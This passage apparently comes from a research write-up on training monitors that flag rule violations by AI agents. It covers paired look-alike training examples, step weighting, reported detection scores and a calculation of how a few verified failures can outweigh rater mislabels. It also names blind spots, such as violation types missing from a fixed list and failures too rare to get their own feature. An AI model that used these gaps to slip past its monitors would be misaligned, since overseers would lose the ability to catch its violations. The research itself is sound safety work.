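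Each unsafe example is paired with a harmless one that has the same goal and opening but differs in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. This keeps the monitor from learning that a whole type of task is dangerous. Tian and colleagues similarly trained models on sessions that contained both a forbidden request and a permitted look-alike, and nearly all violations disappeared.

Gu and colleagues also gave routine steps and steps that call for intervention equal total weight in training, because routine steps are far more common and would otherwise dominate. This weighting affects the monitor the way bursts of practice with frequent targets affect people, and it may likewise make the monitor more likely to raise an alarm.

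Across five test sets, the monitor's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53.0 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for competing open-source monitors. This score reflects the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the new examples contributed.

Because failures are rare, adding a small number of verified examples to the training data can offset raters' mistakes. Suppose a training set of 10 million transcripts contains 100 failures of one kind, and raters marked only ten of them as failures. A classifier with a 50% threshold learns to pass failures of that kind. If the company adds k examples that it knows to be failures, the share labeled correctly becomes (10 + k)/(100 + k), which exceeds half once k is greater than 80. Even in a set of 10 million, 81 verified examples could therefore outweigh the raters' mistakes, provided that they closely resemble the real failures.

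But the company has to know what to collect. Gu and colleagues looked for gaps in a fixed list of violations, and both the models that wrote the examples and the model that checked them could miss a type of violation that isn't on the list. Movva and colleagues don't need a list, because they use software to find how answers differ and then describe the differences in words. But their method sorts each dataset into only 32 features, and the rarest example they highlight occurs in 4% of pairs. A failure that appears once in 10,000 answers would almost certainly not get its own feature.
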